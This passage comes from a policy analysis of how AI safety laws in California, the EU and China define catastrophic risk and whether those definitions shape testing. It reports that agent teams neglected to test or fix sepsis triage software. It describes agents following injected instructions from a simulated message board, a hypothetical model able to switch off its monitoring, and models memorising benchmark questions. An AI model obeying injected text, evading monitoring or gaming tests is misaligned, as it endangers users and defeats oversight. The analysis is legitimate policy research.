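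California's single-incident rule excludes this kind of total, and it could also exclude a very large fraud. If a criminal set Wren to run 40,000 romance scams unattended and each victim lost $30,000, the losses would total $1.2 billion. Theft is on the statute's list, but under the enacted law a prosecutor would have to argue that 40,000 separate deceptions were one incident. They would clearly have counted as one scheme under the earlier draft of SB 53, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* summarises. Neither version would have covered chatbot users' delusions, because neither lists the conduct involved.

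In the EU, people would again dispute whether the harm is specific to advanced capabilities. The rules for high-risk uses are better suited to small harms, because they set no minimum level of harm and apply for as long as the system is in use. The federal purchasing rules don't require anyone to add up harm across users.

System cards don't fill this gap, even when they cover the right subject. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hardest tests don't represent ordinary traffic. If Wren failed in 7% of difficult conversations about self-harm, an outsider couldn't estimate the number of people affected without knowing how often such conversations occur.

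From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. The count won't include users whose distress the operator missed, so a higher count could mean either that more users were in distress or that the operator had become better at noticing it.

### Bias in everyday advice

The rules on hiring tools apply when somebody uses AI to make a decision about another person. Much of what people ask a general-purpose model involves no such decision. Suppose a man and a woman with the same nursing experience each ask Wren what salary to request, and Wren suggests $6,000 less to the woman. Her new employer pays what she asks and never uses AI, so the rules don't apply.

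Giving this advice isn't one of the EU's high-risk uses, but the high-risk rules would apply if another company turned Wren into a tool for setting pay. Larkfield could also conclude in the EU, as with job applications, that the bias isn't systemic because older models share it. State frontier-model laws don't mention discrimination. Under the purchasing rules, a federal agency could ask about political bias, but that doesn't include a salary gap between two nurses.

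Larkfield could test for this with little extra work by using the same paired method as for job applications and comparing the suggested salaries. Anthropic does some voluntary testing for bias. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 finds the model slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5, but a good political score wouldn't reveal a problem with salaries.

### Teams of AI agents

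A model that behaves well alone can behave worse as part of a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the basic version of the team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight coding agents, which couldn't message one another. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times.

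In one task the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. No software could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between saving more patients and keeping costs down.

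Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, produced software whose sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's software. In a test set with 28 sepsis patients, that means 16 or 17 more missed cases. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than about five for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to trade accuracy against page views. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Testing a team on one task may therefore reveal little about how it will do on another.

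Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to try the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it if they noticed it was missing patients. Averaged over the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the recommender.

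The researchers gave the agents a group chat and had them review each other's work, in some versions with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, but these remedies were unreliable. The most dependable remedy had the manager write a safety specification and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task, but it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender task.

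The researchers also had teams of AI agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

All the models came from Anthropic, which limits how far the findings apply. The researchers also treated the single agent's choice as correct, although the teams' software saved money, one of the stated goals. A hospital would still want to know that a team may choose differently from a single agent before it replaced one agent with nine.

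Legal definitions mostly concern a model or a finished product. Sepsis software can be a high-risk medical device in the EU, and if so, its provider has to test it, whoever wrote the code. The provider of a news recommender probably wouldn't have that duty. Under the state laws, a team of AI agents that broke into a power company might count as a catastrophic risk, but bad triage software wouldn't, however many patients died, because its failure doesn't involve a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control. An EU provider might treat unsafe teamwork among agents as loss of control, though nothing in the Code of Practice plainly requires it to test them as a team. The federal purchasing rules don't address teams.

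OpenAI has begun to test how agents deal with strangers. In one experiment for the GPT-6 Astra card, agents doing a browsing task found a simulated message board that encouraged them to leak private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. But OpenAI says none of these measurements cover contact between agents working for the same user in the same coding environment, which is much closer to what Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

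### AI that automates AI research

California's list of catastrophic dangers leaves out automated AI research, which does no direct harm but could make the listed dangers arrive sooner. If research went twice as fast, a model two years away would arrive in one. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The EU's Code of Practice includes automated research under loss of control, although lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to unreleased models. The rules on high-risk uses and federal purchasing don't mention automated research.

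OpenAI and Anthropic both test for self-improvement, in very different ways. OpenAI gives its models research tasks, such as finding 41 real bugs in its own experiments that had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI considers short of its "High" level for self-improvement. Anthropic also looks at its own rate of progress. It concluded in September that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

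A model's test results may not show how much it speeds up a company's research. A company might double its research pace with a model that still fails a fifth of debugging tasks, because staff give it only the work it does well. Outsiders can repeat some of the published tests, but only the company can measure the speed of its research, and it also decides how much acceleration is too much.

Anthropic has gone beyond testing by adding filters that detect when a user wants help developing a frontier model and switch the conversation to the older Opus 4.8, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic initially planned to alter a narrow set of these requests without telling the user, but it dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. Mowshowitz points out that the restriction also hinders Anthropic's competitors. No definition requires the restriction, so no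 regulator has to decide whether it is a safety measure or a commercial one.

### Capable models below the thresholds

As training methods improve, dangerous models can fall below the computation thresholds. Suppose Larkfield trained Wren with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and better methods halved the computation needed every year. By 2028 another company could build an equally capable model with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Those states would not require that company to provide a safety framework or a report on weapons tests.

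*Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller and Matilda, 2026), a briefing for British politicians, criticises the thresholds as rigid, especially in the American laws. In the EU, the Commission can still bring a smaller model under the rules by designating it. Rules on uses and purchasing apply to models of any size, but testers following them would check a small model for accuracy or political bias and would not check whether it could help someone develop a pathogen.

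California's legislators foresaw some of this, finding in SB 53 (AGORA's copy) that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The statute's threshold also includes the computation a developer uses to retrain an earlier model, so Larkfield couldn't stay under it by dividing Wren's training into stages.

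Retraining another company's model is a harder case. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses a thousandth of that amount to remove its refusals. The resulting model is dangerous, and its total training compute is well above the threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up itself has used very little, so it could plausibly argue that the law doesn't apply to it.

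Large companies do test their cheaper models. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model, as "High" in biology and cybersecurity. Without OpenAI's production filters, Luna resisted 74% of a set of attempts to extract high-risk biological help, compared with 97% for Astra, so a cheaper model can need more attention to its safeguards. A small developer with no reputation for safety and no legal duty might not run such tests or publish the results.

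### Narrow and broad definitions

With a narrow definition, a company knows what it has to do. Larkfield can hire virologists to test for biological weapons, but it would struggle to plan a test for "harm to society". Staff time is also limited, so if the law listed thirty harms, a safety team might spend a week on each instead of several months on the one that could kill the most people. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

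Other laws can deal with many of the harms that a narrow definition leaves out. The eight states suing OpenAI didn't need to show a catastrophic risk. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its social networks. SB 53, the statute written for frontier AI, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a chatbot company could reasonably worry more about consumer-protection law.

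Lawsuits are an imperfect substitute, however, because they usually come after people have been hurt and depend on someone noticing the harm. Parents may find a dead teenager's conversations with a chatbot, but the nurse who asked for too little will probably never learn what Wren told her male colleague. It is also hard to say who could sue over research that made a dangerous model arrive a year early.

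Narrow lists also become outdated. The California Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to. The statute schedules no similar review of the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what those companies look for.

The case for narrow definitions is strongest for expensive duties, such as uplift studies and outside audits, and much weaker for disclosure. A legislature could require the costly tests only for catastrophic harms and also require each system card to state whether the developer tested for each failure on a longer list. Larkfield could comply by writing "We did not test Wren in teams", and a hospital planning to use nine agents would know that it had to run the test itself. Some companies would run a token test just to answer yes, so the card would also have to describe each test.

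## Whether the definitions cause the testing

Companies were already testing frontier models for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control when legislators wrote those dangers into law, so the definitions cannot be the original cause of the tests. The definitions could still have led companies to test more, disclose more, or keep up tests they would otherwise have dropped. The evidence so far is thin, but it suggests that the American and European laws have changed companies' documents more than their tests. The link between definition and testing is much closer in China, because the national standard almost prescribes the test.

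### Company lists came first

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. When METR reviewed three frameworks in August 2024, all of them set thresholds for dangerous abilities. The table shows the company lists and the laws in chronological order.

| Date | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | first company framework | voluntary protocol for severe risks |
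| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | sixteen companies promise to publish frameworks |
| August 2024 | METR's review | biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication, automated AI research |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and certain other crimes, loss of control |

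California's legislators acknowledged that SB 53 followed what companies were already doing. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces the bill's finding that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". The finding adds that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic supported the bill on similar grounds, saying it would formalise what it and other companies already did. Anthropic also argued that without a law, companies might be tempted to put growth ahead of safety.

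The frameworks also differ more than they would if companies had copied them from statutes. Eleven of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025 cover biological or chemical weapons. Six cover AI that speeds up AI research, which California's definition leaves out. Cohere's framework doesn't list weapons and focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

Governments may still have influenced the early lists. Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit that two governments hosted, and California was debating SB 1047 while several companies were writing their frameworks. A company that expects a law has a reason to start testing before it passes. The dates can't show how much companies acted from conviction and how much to prepare for regulation.

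Voluntary promises also left gaps. Four more companies joined the original sixteen after Seoul, but only twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not. A law could make the most difference to companies like these.

### What changed after the laws

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions of developers' public frameworks and found that the number of developers with one was still twelve in September 2026. Some effects of the European rules may not be public. Mistral, for example, has signed the Code but is not among the twelve. It would have to give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk, but might not have to publish it in full.

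Zhu traced individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next. Six of the comparisons end with a version from before 2026, and six with a version published after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Adding up Zhu's counts gives these totals:

| Change to a commitment | Six earlier revisions | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 113 | 117 |
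| Strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Added | 52 | 121 |

Companies loosened about as many commitments in 2026 as before, but they added more than twice as many new ones. SB 53 is a plausible reason, since a company whose framework lacked one of the ten required subjects would have had to add it. But Meta alone accounts for 57 of the 121 additions, and the two groups of revisions are not evenly matched. For example, one of the earlier revisions was xAI's edit of a ten-day-old draft, which made a single material change. Zhu considers the sample too small to support a causal claim. The count also doesn't show whether anybody ran another test, because a new commitment is only a promise.

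Zhu mainly asked whether readers could learn about these changes from the company's own explanation, such as a list of changes or a blog post. On the stricter of two measures, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes clearly before 2026 and 67% afterwards. They were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. AI models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

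SB 53 requires a justification for any material modification, but Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision and no published explanation. It is less clear whether xAI broke the law, because the statute doesn't define "material modification" and Zhu applied "material" to individual commitments.

Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is the clearest example of a law producing a document. It went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, each with an itemised list of changes. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the lists against the texts. Meanwhile, it moved its commitments on security audits from its main framework to the compliance document, without connecting the two in its explanation of the revision.

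Comparing companies that signed the EU's Code with those that didn't gives a similarly uncertain result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, and signatories averaged 11.2 points more than the others. Without IBM, which scored 95, the gap falls to about four points. The researchers, one of whom helped write the Code, gathered most of their information before the final version appeared, and they don't think the Code had affected how much companies disclosed. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

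The index also shows how little companies were publishing about risk just before the new rules. Twelve of the thirteen disclosed capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Publishing good capability scores attracts customers, but publishing evidence of danger could help someone sue. The average index score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the questions and the set of companies had changed. Mistral, a signatory, dropped from 55 to 18, and Meta, which refused to sign, dropped from 60 to 31.

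The best evidence that the Code changed what companies test is Google's decision to add harmful manipulation to its framework two months after the Code made it a mandatory risk. But companies also add tests that no frontier-model law requires, such as OpenAI's tests of conversations about mental health. Lawsuits, customers and bad publicity can prompt new tests, so a test that appears after a law may have another cause.

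### Public benchmarks and the Code's four risks

A law can name a danger before anyone has a good test for it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether well-known benchmarks could supply the evidence that the Code calls for. The researchers first found that an AI model's labels agreed substantially with human experts' labels on 597 questions. They then had the model label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code.

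Most of the questions tested whether a model makes things up, answers unreliably or shows social bias. Only 31 concerned hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

When Prandi and colleagues grouped the labels under the Code's four risks, 88% of the questions fell under manipulation and 0.4% under loss of control. The first figure overstates how well manipulation is covered, because it includes every question about bias or false answers, even though a factual error is not in itself manipulation. Only 642 questions, or about 0.3% of the total, dealt directly with persuasion, manipulation or deception.

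The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusion. The six were mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, along with one on bias and one on false beliefs. Prandi and colleagues' survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a biosecurity test called SecureBio, which was not among the six. The study therefore shows that a developer couldn't satisfy the Code with general tests alone, but not that developers had no tests for weapons or loss of control.

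A year later, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks that do address the four risks, and tested 18 models. Because a model may have memorised published questions, the researchers reworded each one and also placed it in a simulated workplace, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task.

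The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the answers. Models scored 14 to 37 points lower when they counted only the worst answer to each question than when they averaged all the answers. Suppose Wren, the invented model from Larkfield, refuses nine versions of a request for help with a nerve agent and answers the tenth. An average makes Wren look fairly safe, but an attacker needs only the tenth answer. The Code's definition of the risk doesn't specify which score matters, so two developers could run identical tests and reach different conclusions.

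Signing the Code was also a poor guide to how models behaved. Mistral signed it, but its models scored lowest overall, at 17.9 out of 100, below those of Meta and DeepSeek, which had not signed.

### China's standard nearly prescribes the test

China leaves developers much less to decide. Its current standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content and sets numerical limits. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

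If Larkfield offered Wren to the Chinese public, it could begin planning its tests from this document alone. It would write a bank of questions likely to draw out risky answers and check a sample of Wren's answers. At least 90% of the sample would have to contain none of the 31 risks. Larkfield would also have to sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. It couldn't pass by making Wren refuse everything, because the standard allows refusals only for questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content.

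*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the standard is formally a recommendation. But since 2023, providers have had to register models that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before release. The standard supports that process, and *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes the standard as one providers must satisfy. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot in China therefore has little practical choice but to follow it.

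Some evidence suggests that Chinese rules shape models as well as paperwork. CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking is far more censored in Chinese than in English. One would expect this difference if the developer had trained the model mainly to pass checks on Chinese answers, though the finding doesn't prove it.

A precise pass rate has its own weaknesses. The standard allows 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 to fail, whether they contain mild stereotypes or instructions for serious crimes, so a provider could meet the rate without fixing the worst problem. The standard also suggests that providers use their question bank to improve the model and then retest it. Unless they keep changing the questions, as the standard recommends, a high score may show only that the model has learned the right answers to that bank.

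Even here, companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the rules. Some of the methods are also older than the final standard, since a technical document that CSET translated earlier already had sections on question banks for risky content and for refusals. In its introduction to the final standard, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

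China is also drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents. *Boiling the Frog* expects it to cover matters such as an agent's permissions, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. Testers would then have to watch what an agent does, which is harder to score as a percentage of acceptable answers.

### Incentives to test less or at the wrong time

SB 53 gives companies some reason to assess their internal models less thoroughly. LawAI points out that large developers send the state summaries on internal use that cover only the assessments they choose to carry out.

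Suppose Larkfield's engineers are using an unreleased successor to Wren. If Larkfield ran ten assessments and found in one that the model can switch off its monitoring software, it would have to tell the state. If it ran only two narrow assessments and missed the problem, it could send a shorter, more reassuring summary. Larkfield's published framework limits the temptation to test less only to the extent that it commits the company to particular assessments.

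Arnold and Llerena warn of the same problem wherever a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment that has no minimum requirements. LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research. Larkfield would then have to address loss of control even if it had not planned to assess it. It would also have to tell the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level in its last report. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies have cut back on assessments, since the summaries are confidential.

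California requires companies to publish reports on new models by release, so testers have a deadline just when the company is most eager to launch. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that reporting on a regular schedule would save time and remove the incentive to rush.

A release deadline can also come too late, because a model can do harm before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. Companies' own frameworks are often better on this point than the deadline for public reports. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared specify when or how often the company tests, and such schedules typically include tests during training and after release. In Europe, signatories of the Code must assess risks throughout a model's life.

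A company can also technically comply with a rule by setting a threshold so vague that nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of AI research ability partly as "substantially accelerating" progress, for example doubling it, compared with 2020–2024. According to Zhu, a later version removed the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An evaluator could at least try to measure a doubling, but the new wording leaves much more to the company's judgment, as did the ambiguous safeguard promise in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

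Test results can be equally uninformative. Prandi and colleagues cite research suggesting that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability and size, as well as evidence that some models have memorised test questions. A developer that has to publish results could choose an old benchmark on which every recent model does well and still report its results accurately.

Albergotti quotes an analyst for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That fairly describes much of the law, but a law that punished only tangible harm would do nothing about a catastrophe until it had happened. Better paperwork would help, and Zhu proposes making companies list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Under that rule, Google DeepMind would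 have had to state that it was removing a number from its threshold, and critics could have asked why.

### Voluntary tests and binding rules

Some critics think companies' tests have shaped the laws more than the reverse. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that voluntary evaluations steer regulators towards standards that the industry controls. A company that designs the tests becomes the technical authority on them, and legislators then find it natural to let it set its own thresholds.

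Yew and Judge quote the companies' arguments. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that it should focus on helping "nascent" testing practices mature. In 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the "nascency" of evaluation science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless. An uplift study can reveal a real danger and also help persuade a legislator that no mandatory test is necessary.

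California fits this account fairly well, because SB 53 dropped SB 1047's mandatory tests and mostly requires developers to publish and follow frameworks like those they were already writing.

But the companies were right that the science was immature. Bommasani and colleagues also described a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". They recommended drawing on several kinds of evidence and making thresholds easy to update or replace. If legislators had written the popular benchmarks of 2025 into law, developers would have had to test their models on thousands of exam questions and almost none about loss of control. A fixed pass mark would have been equally hard to defend, because Emmerson and colleagues' scores changed considerably when they used a different method to add up the results.

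This is a good reason to keep particular questions and scores out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to let each company decide whether to test for a named danger or whether an outsider may check the result. Bommasani and colleagues themselves want independent verification alongside the industry's expertise. A legislature can require tests for a list of dangers, give qualified outsiders access and make companies publish their methods, while leaving the choice of questions to people who can revise them every few months. The EU's Code comes fairly close to this for its four mandatory risks, except that much of the evidence goes only to the AI Office.

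The companies' positions have also changed since 2024. Anthropic now calls for mandatory outside tests, and OpenAI calls for a stricter SB 53. These requests are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies use voluntary tests only to prevent binding rules. The companies may still have a commercial motive, because a company that already runs expensive tests loses little, and may gain, when a law makes its competitors run them too.
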